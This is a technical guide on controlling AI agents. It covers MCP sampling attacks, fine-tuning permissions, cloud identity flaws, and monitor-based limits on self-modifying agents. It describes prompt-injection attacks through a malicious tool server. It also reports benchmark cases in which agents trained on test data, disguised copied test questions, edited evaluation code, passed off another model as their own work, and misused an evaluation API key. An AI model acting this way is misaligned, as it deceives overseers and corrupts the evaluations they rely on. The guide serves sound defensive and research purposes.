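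Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) leaves the most important safeguard optional. It states that a person "should" always be able to refuse a request, but "should" is weaker than "must" in a specification, so an application can comply without asking anyone. Rate limits are also only recommended. The host must respect the server's limit on the length of an answer, but this does little to protect the host because the server sets the limit.

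Unit 42 tested the feature with a malicious tool server that offered to summarize code. The server attacked one unnamed coding assistant in three ways.

- **Using up tokens.** The server added a hidden request for a fictional story. The user saw only the code summary but paid for about 1,000 extra words.
- **Changing later answers.** The server got the model to include an instruction in its reply. The instruction stayed in the conversation, and the assistant answered the next question in pirate speak.
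- **Using a tool covertly.** The server's hidden text made the model write a file to the user's disk, and the only mention of this was buried in the summary.

The first attack worked so well partly because this assistant condensed tool output before showing it. Other applications may display the full text. In the third attack, the malicious server itself provided the file-writing tool, so it gained less new authority than it would have if the tool had belonged to a different server. Unit 42 considers such an attack possible but did not demonstrate one.

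A token cap might not catch the first attack. Suppose the support agent's ticket-search server used sampling to add 1,000 words to each of the 1,000 tickets a day that go to the large model. This would add roughly 1.3 million tokens a day, less than the 1.5 million the daily cap leaves spare. A separate budget for each tool server would expose the extra usage.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated sampling in its July 28, 2026 version. The project gives low adoption and complexity as the main reasons, and adds that sampling was the most security-sensitive of the three features it was retiring. Sampling will keep working until at least July 28, 2027, the earliest date on which Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows a new version to remove it.

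A server can still ask the host to run a model. It does this by answering a tool call with a request for more input and putting the sampling request inside that answer. The host runs the model and repeats the tool call with the result attached. In older versions, a server sent its sampling request over a connection that the host kept open, but that call now fails on a new connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, which covers the official Python software, the embedded requests reach the same handler in the host as the old ones did. A host that doesn't need sampling should remove that handler and stop advertising the feature.

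MCP's guidance is for servers to call model providers directly instead. Servers then no longer use the host's tokens, but their model calls bypass the host's allowlist and gateway, as the ticket-search tool's own calls already do.

### Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden result

Most of these checks apply to one call at a time, so they can miss unacceptable combinations of calls. For example, it may not be acceptable for an agent to email a ticket to a supplier, even if it is allowed to read tickets and email suppliers. Some researchers conclude that fixed permissions can't control agents at all.

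*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether an agent is safe. An agent could simulate another program and delete the system's files only if that program eventually finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program will finish, which no algorithm can do.

The proof is correct but doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It shows that no check can stop every dangerous agent without also stopping some safe ones. A runtime can still withhold permission to delete files without predicting whether the agent will try. The authority bound also avoids prediction by assuming the worst case, so it will sometimes rule out a harmless arrangement.

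Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a check that looks only at the current step will miss how a harmless step, such as listing files, can prepare for a harmful one. The designers of these systems have proposed several ways to take earlier steps into account.

AgentCap lets a policy forbid certain rights from coexisting in the same session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analysis tool checked all 28 pairs of rights in an eight-right customer-service policy. It found that no permitted pair combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out, but that the rules had accidentally made it impossible to delete a customer record.

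AgentCap turns a ban on combining three rights into a ban on each pair, so a policy can't allow two of the rights together while refusing the combination of all three. The ban also ends with the session, so an agent could save ticket text to a file in one session and email it in the next. The researchers leave cross-session data tracking to future work.

Before a task can read protected data, Silverlock's Trust Ratchet removes the rights that the policy lists, such as sending data outside the company, and waits for every enforcement point to confirm the change. The removed rights return only in a newly authorized task. The support agent begins nearly every task by reading a ticket, so in practice this would ban nearly all its outside communication. Silverlock acknowledges that such a broad policy will also block harmless work.

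AIRGuard records past steps and checks them for suspicious sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server. This blocks less, but it depends on recognizing the sequence.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) raises the related objection that a call can be permitted and well-formed even though the facts that justified it have gone out of date. It proposes mandatory checks on the whole task, such as whether its information is current and whether a qualified reviewer is available. If any check fails or returns no answer, the action stops, even if results elsewhere are good.

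He tested the idea on file changes proposed by a coding agent. At its published settings, a rule that added up risk scores let through 56 of 63 constructed cases that a system should block. Once he had tuned it with hindsight, it did as well as the mandatory checks. A model from another company then wrote new cases without seeing the system, and the mandatory checks and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 attacks. Neither rule could respond to a danger that no detector had been built to detect.

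That result favors removing a dangerous combination over trying to detect it. Instead of sending ticket text to the research agent, the company could have the support agent choose a product from a list of 400. The research agent would then have web access but no customer data to leak. A compromised support agent could still encode data in its choices, but each choice conveys less than 9 bits, so a 16-digit card number would take at least seven questions. A limit of two questions per ticket would make that slow, and the odd pattern of choices would show up in the logs.

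## Granting and limiting permission to fine-tune

Under the inventory, the support agent's only right over training is to propose a job, which a separate training identity starts. In managed fine-tuning, the customer sends a request and the provider runs the training on its own machines. The sample request for Mantle in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* contains a base model, a training file, a method, a grader and three settings. Anyone with unrestricted permission to create jobs can choose all of these.

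Somebody also has to decide where the trained model goes, who evaluates it and who promotes it. A fine-tuning permission therefore has seven parts.

| Part | What can go wrong if the agent chooses freely | What Mantle's access rules can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It trains an expensive or untested model, or builds on a faulty earlier version | The model |
| Training data | It includes poisoned, mislabeled or confidential examples | The files |
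| Method and settings | It picks a grader that rewards wrong answers, or settings that make the model memorize tickets | Nothing |
| Compute and spending | It starts too many jobs, or jobs that are too large | Nothing |
| Where the result is stored | An outsider can copy or replace the model | The project in which the job runs |
| Evaluation | It picks a test that its model will pass | Nothing |
| Promotion | It puts an untested model in front of customers | Which models each identity may call |

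### What each choice can do

Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . tuningJobs* shows that a tuning job can start from a model the customer has already tuned, as well as from the provider's original. If version 8 of the ticket sorter has a hidden fault, a version 9 trained from it may inherit the fault. Starting from the provider's original model each month avoids this, but the training data then has to cover everything that earlier rounds taught.

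A few hundred bad examples can be enough to plant a behavior, so the agent should not choose the fine-tuning data. Confidentiality is another reason, since AWS's *Encryption of custom models* warns that fine-tuned models can repeat some of their training data. The ticket sorter can leak very little if the runtime discards any output that isn't one of the 30 category names. But a model trained on the same tickets to write replies could give one customer's details to another.

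The agent might also influence the training data without uploading anything. According to AWS, customers can use stored logs of earlier model calls directly as data for reinforcement fine-tuning. If the company did this, anyone able to call the model could add examples to a later training set.

The fine-tuning method determines what else the job needs to access. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, only needs to read the data. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model supplies the answers, so the job also needs permission to call the teacher. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs permission to run the grader that scores the model's answers.

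AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) describes reinforcement fine-tuning as needing only a small set of prompts. A reviewer could read every prompt and still miss a fault in the grader.

The sample policies in AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models* are too broad for an agent's training jobs. One allows the use of any grading function with a given name, in any AWS account, so the company should insert its own account number. Another, for grading functions that use a model to judge answers, lets the function call every foundation model on Bedrock, so anyone who can edit the function could call them all through it.

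The settings affect both cost and memorization. If a dataset has *n* examples averaging *ℓ* tokens, and the model passes over it *e* times, the job trains on

*T* = *n* × *ℓ* × *e* tokens.

*T* is 12 million tokens for two passes over 12,000 tickets of 500 tokens each. Ten passes would take 60 million tokens and give the model many more chances to memorize individual tickets. The company should calculate *T* before it submits a job, because stopping one later is unreliable. Google promises only to make its best effort to cancel a tuning job.

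Whoever submits a fine-tuning job to Bedrock can't send the trained weights to a location of their choice. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* explains that Bedrock keeps the weights in storage AWS controls and puts only the metrics in the customer's storage.

On other platforms, the storage destination can be a weak point even when the user doesn't choose it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a user uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the library used a predictable name and checked only that the bucket existed, not who owned it. An outsider who owned a bucket with that name could have replaced the model before Google loaded it. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0, released on April 15, 2026. Upgrading to that version or later removes the flaw,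 and naming a bucket they own keeps users from depending on the default.

A training request can also include evaluation. Google lets the submitter choose the model that scores the result, so an agent free to choose any model could pick a lenient one. Companies that tested their models on OpenAI's Evals platform need a replacement, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the platform's shutdown date as November 30, 2026.

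Promoting a model to production may not require a separate step. In Mantle, a fine-tuned model and its checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) can answer requests as soon as the fine-tuning job succeeds. The company therefore has to restrict which models its production identities may call. Otherwise, an application could switch to a new or partly trained model just by changing the model name in its requests.

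### Enforcing the choices

Mantle's two conditions on `CreateFineTuningJob` let a policy accept a job only if

*m* ∈ *M* and *F* ⊆ *A*,

where *m* is the base model, *M* the set of permitted models, *F* the files in the request and *A* the set of approved files.

The files condition uses identifiers, so a reviewer can approve a dataset by adding its identifier to the policy. AWS lists actions for creating, reading and deleting files in Mantle, but none for changing one, so the job should use exactly the file the reviewer read. The older Bedrock service reads training data from a storage bucket, where somebody could replace a file after the review. The company should block further writes to that bucket or check the file's hash just before it submits the job.

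In AWS's policy language, a `ForAllValues` condition on a list passes if the request contains no value. A policy that uses it should therefore also require a value to be present, as AWS does in a sample policy for marketplace subscriptions.

OpenAI's single "Write" permission for fine-tuning is coarser, and the sample "Model Engineer" role in OpenAI's guide combines it with permission to upload files and call models. OpenAI does, however, recommend separate projects for experiments, staging and production. Mantle has offered projects for a similar purpose since February 2026.

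The company can limit the method, the settings and the spending by writing a small submission program. The program holds the training identity, accepts a file identifier from the agent and fills in every other field itself. Like the compiler in Hardy's example, the program has more rights than its caller, so it must not let the agent supply the name of a grader or a role.

Following AWS's setup instructions would give this program too much access. The program only needs to start jobs, but AWS tells customers who use a Bedrock API key to attach the `AmazonBedrockMantleFullAccess` policy. Direct web requests can use ordinary AWS credentials instead of the key, so the company could try those credentials with a narrow role and check that jobs still start.

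### The identity that runs the job

A Bedrock fine-tuning job runs under its own identity, as a custom training job on Google Cloud does. That identity is a service role, which the submitter names in the request. As with batch jobs, the submitter needs the `iam:PassRole` permission for that role.

AWS illustrates the danger with a user called Alice, who has no access to stored files. If she can pass a service a role that does, the service can act on those files for her. Managed fine-tuning limits this risk because the provider's code runs the job. But if the service role can read every file in the company, an agent that can't open the payroll file could still have a job train a model on it, then ask the model about salaries.

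The company can limit the right to pass roles in several ways.

- The permission should name one role. AWS advises against a wildcard in most cases, because it could let the holder pass any role.
- The `iam:PassedToService` condition should name Bedrock, so that the submitter can't give the role to another service.
- The policy should not rely on tags attached to the role, since AWS warns that this gives unreliable results.
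- Auditors should look at the record of each job's creation. Passing a role produces no log entry of its own.

The role also needs limits. In AWS's sample policies, it can only read the training and validation data and write metrics to an output bucket. Its trust policy lets only Bedrock use it, and only for customization jobs in the company's account. AWS's *Model customization access and security* calls the limits on job type and account optional, but a company has little reason to omit them.

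AWS also suggests using a condition on the folder's path to limit the role to one folder. That condition applies to listing files, so the policy should also name the folder in its rule for reading them.

Another sample blocks all access to the training bucket except through one private network connection. It would also block the reviewer, unless the reviewer uses the same connection.

Google has a rule similar to PassRole. Whoever starts a tuning job needs the `actAs` permission on the account the job runs under. If the request doesn't specify an account, Google uses a default one that it manages. Several security reports have found such default accounts too powerful.

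Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (November 2024) found that a user with only the permission to create custom training jobs on Vertex AI could use the job's default identity to read all the project's stored files and database tables. Unit 42 also found that deploying one malicious model exposed every other model deployed in the project, including fine-tuned adapters. Google fixed both problems. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and separating test environments from production.

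Similar problems appeared in neighboring services. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed that two read-only permissions in the "Vertex AI Viewer" role were enough to take over the identity of a computing cluster. That identity could read and write stored files and database tables. A second route started from permission to update a deployed agent. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

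In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that the default identity of agents deployed on Vertex AI could read every storage bucket in the project. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default with an account of their own. Replacing the default is also the best remedy for tuning jobs, because fixing one service's default doesn't change the others. The danger is greater when an agent supplies its own training code, because that code can use every permission the job has.

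### Separate keys for making and using a model

Encryption can provide a second way to separate permission to train a model from permission to call it. Bedrock encrypts every custom model, and the customer can supply the key. The key's policy then controls what each role can do.

The role that makes the model needs permission to describe the key, generate data keys, decrypt, and create grants, which let Bedrock use the key on the company's behalf. The role that calls the model needs only permission to decrypt. If somebody accidentally gives the support agent permission to start training jobs, the agent still can't create a model encrypted with this key.

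The key doesn't stop the training role from calling the model it made, because that role can also decrypt. To prevent this, the company has to withhold `InvokeModel` from the role.

A submitter can also get around the barrier by leaving the key out of the request. Bedrock then uses a key that AWS owns, so the customer's key policy has no effect. The submission program should therefore fill in the key, and whoever promotes a model should check which key encrypts it.

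The company can remove the training role's access to the key after each job, but it must take care not to revoke the model's primary grant at the same time. Bedrock relies on that grant for as long as the model is in use, so revoking it would stop the ticket sorter from working. The company might revoke it deliberately to shut down the sorter in an emergency.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose that reviewing a dataset takes six hours and reviewing a model's test results takes two.

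| Arrangement | Waiting | Staff time for one job | Staff time for four jobs, one promoted | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes and a person submits; a person also promotes | Before training and before promotion | 8 hours | 26 hours | The reviewers miss something |
| The agent submits and a person promotes | Before promotion | 2 hours | 2 hours | The agent trains on unreviewed data, or keeps trying until a bad model passes |
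| Both are automatic within fixed bounds | None | None, apart from maintaining the tests | None, apart from maintaining the tests | Whatever the tests miss reaches customers |

The second arrangement suits experiments, where most models never go into use. The company can strengthen it by reviewing, after training, only the data used for the model it wants to promote. This review takes eight hours no matter how many jobs the agent runs. By then, though, the agent has spent the money, and any confidential data is already in the other models.

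Full automation is reasonable if trusted staff write all the training data and mistakes are easy to correct. A gradual launch reduces the damage from a bad model. If a new ticket sorter handles 5% of tickets for its first three days, it sorts 3,000 tickets instead of 60,000 before anyone must decide whether to continue. But a fault triggered only by a rare cue may not appear in those 3,000 tickets.

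The support agent should have the first arrangement because customers write its training text and could deliberately poison it, and because a two-day wait matters little for a job that runs once a month.

### What an approver can check

A script can check that every example in the dataset matches a ticket in the ticket system, has one of the 30 category labels, and appears only once. It can also search for card numbers and compare the mix of labels with last month's. These checks catch careless mistakes and forged tickets, but not a real ticket with a wrong label.

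Somebody has to read a random sample of the tickets to find the bad examples. Reading 700 of 12,000 tickets gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example if there are 50, but only 45% if there are 10. At 30 seconds each, reading 700 tickets takes about six hours.

If staff normally mislabel 3% of tickets, the sample will also contain about 21 innocent errors, and a planted one may look just like them. Patterns are more informative than single errors, so several wrong labels that share an unusual phrase, a customer or a date deserve a closer look.

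How the company selects tickets may protect it better than reading them would. If it picks 12,000 of the month's 600,000 tickets at random, each has a 2% chance of being chosen, so an attacker who wants 50 tickets in the training set would have to send about 2,500. A limit of five tickets per customer would also force the attacker to use at least ten accounts. Both protections disappear if the agent chooses the tickets.

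Rare categories are more exposed. If the company takes 400 tickets from each category and one category receives only 1,000 a month, an attacker needs to send 125 tickets there to get 50 selected.

Some problems cannot be found by reviewing the training data. Harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and text written by another model can carry a trait that no reader would notice. The approver can at least exclude model-written labels. Catching the other effects requires testing the finished model.

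### The support agent's monthly policy

The ticket sorter is a fine-tuned Nova model on the older Bedrock service, so this policy relies on a service role and a submission program instead of Mantle's conditions. The numbers are examples, and a real company should set them from its own records.

| Part | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent may propose one job a month and explain why, but may not choose the tickets | The agent has no training permission and no write access to the data |
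| Base model | The same original Nova model every month | Submission program |
| Training data | 12,000 tickets, 400 per category and at most five per customer, with the category that staff recorded when they closed the ticket | Export program that the agent can't edit |
| Data review | One person reads 700 random tickets and rejects the dataset if more than 35 labels (5%) are wrong | The submission program requires the reviewer's approval and a matching file hash |
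| Method and settings | Supervised fine-tuning, two passes, and the same learning rate as for the current version | Submission program |
| Spending | At most 15 million training tokens per job, and one retry a month | Submission program, which counts before it submits |
| Job identity | A service role that can read only this month's training and validation folders and write only metrics | The role's policy, with PassRole limited to this role and to Bedrock |
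| Result | Encrypted with the company's key, with no copying to other accounts or Regions | Submission program, key policy and an explicit denial of copy jobs |
| Evaluation | 3,000 recent tickets that are not in the training data, 100 per category | A testing identity that can't train models or change the production deployment |
| Promotion | A second person promotes the model if it passes, and keeps the old version | Only that person may update the production deployment |

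The testing identity runs the new model on a separate deployment. The support agent can't call that deployment, because the agent's policy lists only the production deployment.

For promotion, the new model has to sort tickets measurably better than the current one. Both models sort the same 3,000 test tickets. Let *g* be the number that only the new model gets right, and *h* the number that only the old model gets right. The new model passes if

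*g* − *h* > 1.96 × √(*g* + *h*).

The right-hand side is the usual 95% margin for chance. If *g* is 150 and *h* is 90, the difference of 60 exceeds the margin of about 30, so the new model passes, and it is 2 percentage points more accurate. If *g* is 120 and *h* is 105, the difference of 15 is below the margin of 29, so the company keeps the old model. A model that is no better than the old one has about a 2.5% chance of passing. The one permitted retry raises this to 5%, and 20 attempts would raise it to 40%.

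An average can hide a serious decline in one category, so the new model also fails if it gets at least 10 fewer answers right out of 100 than the old model in any category. A stricter limit would often reject good models by chance. Suppose the two models are equally good, and each of the 30 categories has eight tickets that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A limit of six would then reject the new model about 66% of the time.

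The last two tests check for changes outside ticket sorting. The new model gets 500 tickets with hidden instructions and passes only if it follows no more of them than the current model does. It also gets 200 general questions, each asked once plainly and once in the format of a ticket, because some faults appear only on prompts that resemble the training data. Any harmful answer stops the promotion until somebody has investigated it. The approval covers only ticket sorting, so a team that wants to use the model to write replies has to test it again for that job.

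The reviews take about eight hours a month. If the categories are equally common, a gain of 2 percentage points means 12,000 more correctly sorted tickets a month, which easily justifies the time. In a month with no measurable gain, the company keeps its existing model. After several such months, it should train less often.

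## Agents that write and run their own training code

The company can control the ticket sorter's monthly training because the provider runs the job and only the submission program may start it. An agent with a shell (a way to run commands on a machine), a GPU and an open-weight model can train without the provider. It can write a script that loads the model, adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples and saves the result as a new file. The script never calls `CreateFineTuningJob` or any similar action, so a policy that denies those actions doesn't stop it, and the provider's logs don't show the training.

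Suppose the company gives a coding agent a machine with one GPU and asks it to train a better ticket sorter from an open model. The provider's permissions no longer help, so the company has to limit what the agent can use for training and where the trained model can go.

| What to limit | Rule for the coding agent | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | One GPU for 10 hours, with a timer the agent can't change | Training a small model can take much less time |
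| Network | No internet, only a company server with copies of approved models and datasets | Flaws in that server |
| Credentials | No provider keys and no cloud identity | Keys that somebody leaves in a file |
| Files | Read-only training tickets, one folder to write in, and the test tickets on another machine | The agent can edit its own copy of the training tickets |
| Submission | One model a month, which goes to the testing identity | Faults that the tests miss |

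Limiting an agent's hardware does little to prevent training. A common method of training every weight needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight, or 64 GB for a model with 4 billion weights. With a LoRA adapter, the original weights take only 2 bytes each, or 8 GB. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 2 GB, plus some memory for the adapter and the data, so an ordinary gaming card would be enough. A time limit is more useful because it restricts how many versions the agent can try.

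The submission rule matters most to customers, because a model in the agent's folder can't be used to serve them until somebody imports and promotes it. The testing identity should accept only weights stored in a file format that can't contain code, and should add its own copies of the configuration and tokenizer.

### What agents did with one GPU and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents do this kind of work with almost no restrictions. Each agent received a small base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) and a benchmark to improve it on. The agent had 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-center GPU, with unrestricted internet access. It received no training data or starter code, and nobody answered its questions.

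The four base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Pairing each with seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations. The leading agents attempted each combination three times, for a total of 84 runs.

Agents were instructed not to train on the test questions or answers, change the evaluation code, or fine-tune any model other than the one provided. Another AI agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, then read the code from each run. If it found that an agent had trained on test data or used a forbidden model, the run received the untrained model's score.

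In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It searched the web for a dataset and wrote a LoRA training script that filtered more than 70 of the test's functions out of the training data. The first attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after almost six hours, so the agent cut the dataset to 20,000. It then downloaded a missing configuration file, fixed an error and trained again. Gemma's score on the test rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes.

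The agent's own model calls cost $4.62, and renting the GPU would have cost up to about $30. A job that small might not trigger a monthly spending alert.

The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own training had achieved smaller gains. If *b* is the base model's score on a benchmark and *s* is the score of the developers' finished model, the weight is proportional to

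1 / (*s* − *b*).

The table shows average scores across the four models, in percent.

| Model or agent | Overall | Function calling (BFCL) | School math (GSM8K) | Python (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Competition math (AIME 2025) | Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | Creative writing (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' finished models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 70.2 |
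| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| Base models, with examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 | 19.1 | 7.2 |
| Base models, without examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but the increase overstates what the training taught them. Base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised the overall score to 18.1% without any training. Function calling, which requires a model to write a correctly formatted request to a tool, has the lowest weight of the seven benchmarks but accounts for about 36% of Opus 4.6's gain.

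Agents did best on narrow tasks. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's finished version. In another result, an agent-trained SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for its developers' version. The developers' models also have to hold conversations, write code and refuse harmful requests, so these results don't show that agents are better trainers in general. But sorting tickets into 30 categories is also a narrow task, so the company has reason to expect useful results from its coding agent.

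Scores rose quickly, from 9.9% for agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 23.2% for those based on Opus 4.6 roughly six months later. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks newer results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The models in the March 2026 paper are several releases old, so the company shouldn't treat their scores as the limit of what agents can do now.

### How agents broke the training rules

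The judge raised 23 flags against five agents for contamination, meaning the use of test material in training. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in its 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

The agents used test material to train their models. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them 10 times so that the model would memorize them. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 copied test questions into their scripts and described them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 also studied which function-calling questions its model got wrong, then wrote training data for those failures. In one case, it renamed the functions in copied problems but left the logic unchanged.

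Some contamination may have been accidental. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the Python test. The function-calling test has a subset called "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it for three of the four base models. A person in a hurry could make either mistake, but renaming the functions is much harder to explain as an accident.

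Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, citing Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The judge can also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

Other agents interfered with the evaluation or replaced the model. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in Codex edited the evaluation code to raise its score. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developers' finished Qwen3-1.7B as its own work and wrote a comment in the script saying so. Gemini 3 Pro changed the architecture name in a model's configuration so that the evaluation would use a different prompt format, then reported the change in its final message.

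The company's limits would prevent most of this. The coding agent couldn't copy test tickets or edit the evaluation code if both were on another machine. It couldn't change the test's prompt format if the testing identity supplied the configuration, and it couldn't download a finished model if the company's server had only base models.

The testing identity should return only an overall score, to stop the agent from training on the exact tickets its model got wrong. The agent still needs to see individual errors to improve its model, so the company should give it a separate set of practice tickets.

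The agent could also alter its copy of the training tickets, for example by changing labels. The company could rerun the agent's final script on the original tickets, on a machine the agent can't reach, and test the resulting model instead. With a similar GPU and time limit, the rerun would cost up to about $30 more. Somebody would still have to read the script, because it could also alter data while it runs.

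### The evaluation key

Two of PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks, creative writing and health advice, use GPT-5 mini to grade answers. The evaluation script therefore needed an OpenAI key, which the agents could read. To stop agents from using the key to generate training data, the researchers added a warning to the script that forbade using OpenAI's API for anything except evaluation. The warning made this much less common but didn't eliminate it.

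GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule against generating data with OpenAI's API while training Qwen3-4B for creative writing. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted the rule and switched to public datasets. Its next attempts failed, and the trained models produced garbled text. At about hour seven, with about three hours left, it considered having an OpenAI model write 200–500 prompts and responses in several languages. It then ran a script that called GPT-4o mini.

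The agent didn't mention the rule again before breaking it. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context, the limited text it can consider at once. That is plausible after hours of work, but the trace doesn't prove it. The company would need the same control either way, because the agent's key allows the call whether the agent forgot the rule or ignored it.

A restricted key would have helped only if the restriction matched the task. A key that worked only with GPT-5 mini would have blocked the call to GPT-4o mini, but the agent could have changed the model name in its script and used GPT-5 mini to generate the data.

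A spending cap would probably have missed it too. The health test has 245 questions, so evaluating a model on it 10 times takes at least 2,450 grading calls. A budget large enough for that would also have covered a few hundred calls for training data.

Moving the key to a separate evaluation service would have prevented this use of it. The agent would hand over its trained model, and the service would run the model on the test questions, write the grading requests itself and return a single number, so the agent would never have a key or receive any text from the grader. The trained model's answers could still contain instructions aimed at the grader, so the service would have to treat them as untrusted, but such an attack could at most produce a false score.

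The service wouldn't stop the agent from getting synthetic data elsewhere. In another run, Opus 4.5 wrote health questions and answers itself, which the rules allowed. An agent could also download an open model and use it to generate examples on the same GPU. A company that wants to keep model-written data out of training must therefore control which data enters the final training run, as well as who has a key.

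Searching the agent's code for forbidden calls is a poor substitute for removing the API key. According to the model page for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, one such check in a benchmark wrongly flagged programs that used OpenAI's software library only to reach a model on the same machine. The developers replaced the check with an AI agent that reads the code, which can also make mistakes. A firewall that blocks OpenAI's servers would stop the outside calls without affecting local ones, however the code is written.

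### Cheating by newer models

The models in PostTrainBench are old by December 2026 standards, and some newer ones cheat much less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, a security startup, gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

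Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Over 100 independent opportunities, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and at a rate of 4.1% the chance is more than 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because real work may offer fewer or less tempting opportunities than the test did.

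The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the lowest rate, and the next lowest was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

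Explicit rules don't always work, even when the model has no reason to have forgotten them. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code and told it not to reproduce code from memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

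Irregular calls this reward hacking, but a model may not be able to tell reliably whether it is remembering code or working it out. Either way, Irregular is right that organizations should test how well a model follows task restrictions before giving it more access.

These tests can help the company choose a model for its coding agent, and a model that cheats less will waste less GPU time. But even the lowest cheating rate measured is too high to justify leaving a key or the test answers where the agent can get them.

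### When the agent trains its own successor

An agent can also influence the training of the model it runs on, as the support agent does when it proposes a new version of the ticket sorter.

One concern is that a model might act on its beliefs about training. OpenAI has described "metagaming" in one of its experimental models, which reasoned at length about how its answers would be graded. For example, a model might correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that graders want it to follow every instruction. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, the experimental model's reasoning about grading had become so elaborate that the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training.

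These examples came from hypothetical scenarios, and they show models reasoning about training rather than trying to control it. But an agent with a mistaken idea of what graders want could include that mistake in its successor's training data. If the successor prepared the next dataset, the mistake might persist for several generations.

The company can limit the harm by making sure that a change in weights never gives the agent new permissions. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, in which an agent can learn new skills and change its memory or weights while the limits on its actions stay fixed outside the model.

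1. The operator writes down the agent's purpose, the actions it must never take and the most it may do. The system calculates a hash of this record, which serves as the agent's identity, and recalculates it at every start-up so that anyone can check it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a monitor works out what the action would do, such as changing a test file or reading a password. It ignores the agent's own description of the action.
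3. The monitor allows the action only if all its effects are on the operator's list. It refuses everything else.
4. The system records what the agent did in a log to which it can only add entries.
5. Only an update with the operator's signature can widen the limits, and it changes the identity hash. The agent can make its own limits stricter without a signature.

If *E* is the set of effects that the monitor finds in an action and *C* is the set the operator permits, the action runs only when

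*E* ⊆ *C*.

The monitor can catch permitted actions that combine into a forbidden one, such as sending a secret out, only if it has a separate entry for the combined effect.

The paper proves an upper bound on the chance that an agent ever exceeds its limits during a run:

*P*(violation) ≤ *δ*(monitor) + *δ*(bypass) + *δ*(forgery).

The bound's three terms are the chances that the monitor misjudges a forbidden action, that an action gets around the monitor, and that somebody forges the identity. The bound contains no term for what the agent has learned, so even a badly mistaken agent can't gain permissions by learning. The proof assumes that the agent can't write to the identity record, the limits, the stored signatures or the monitor's code.

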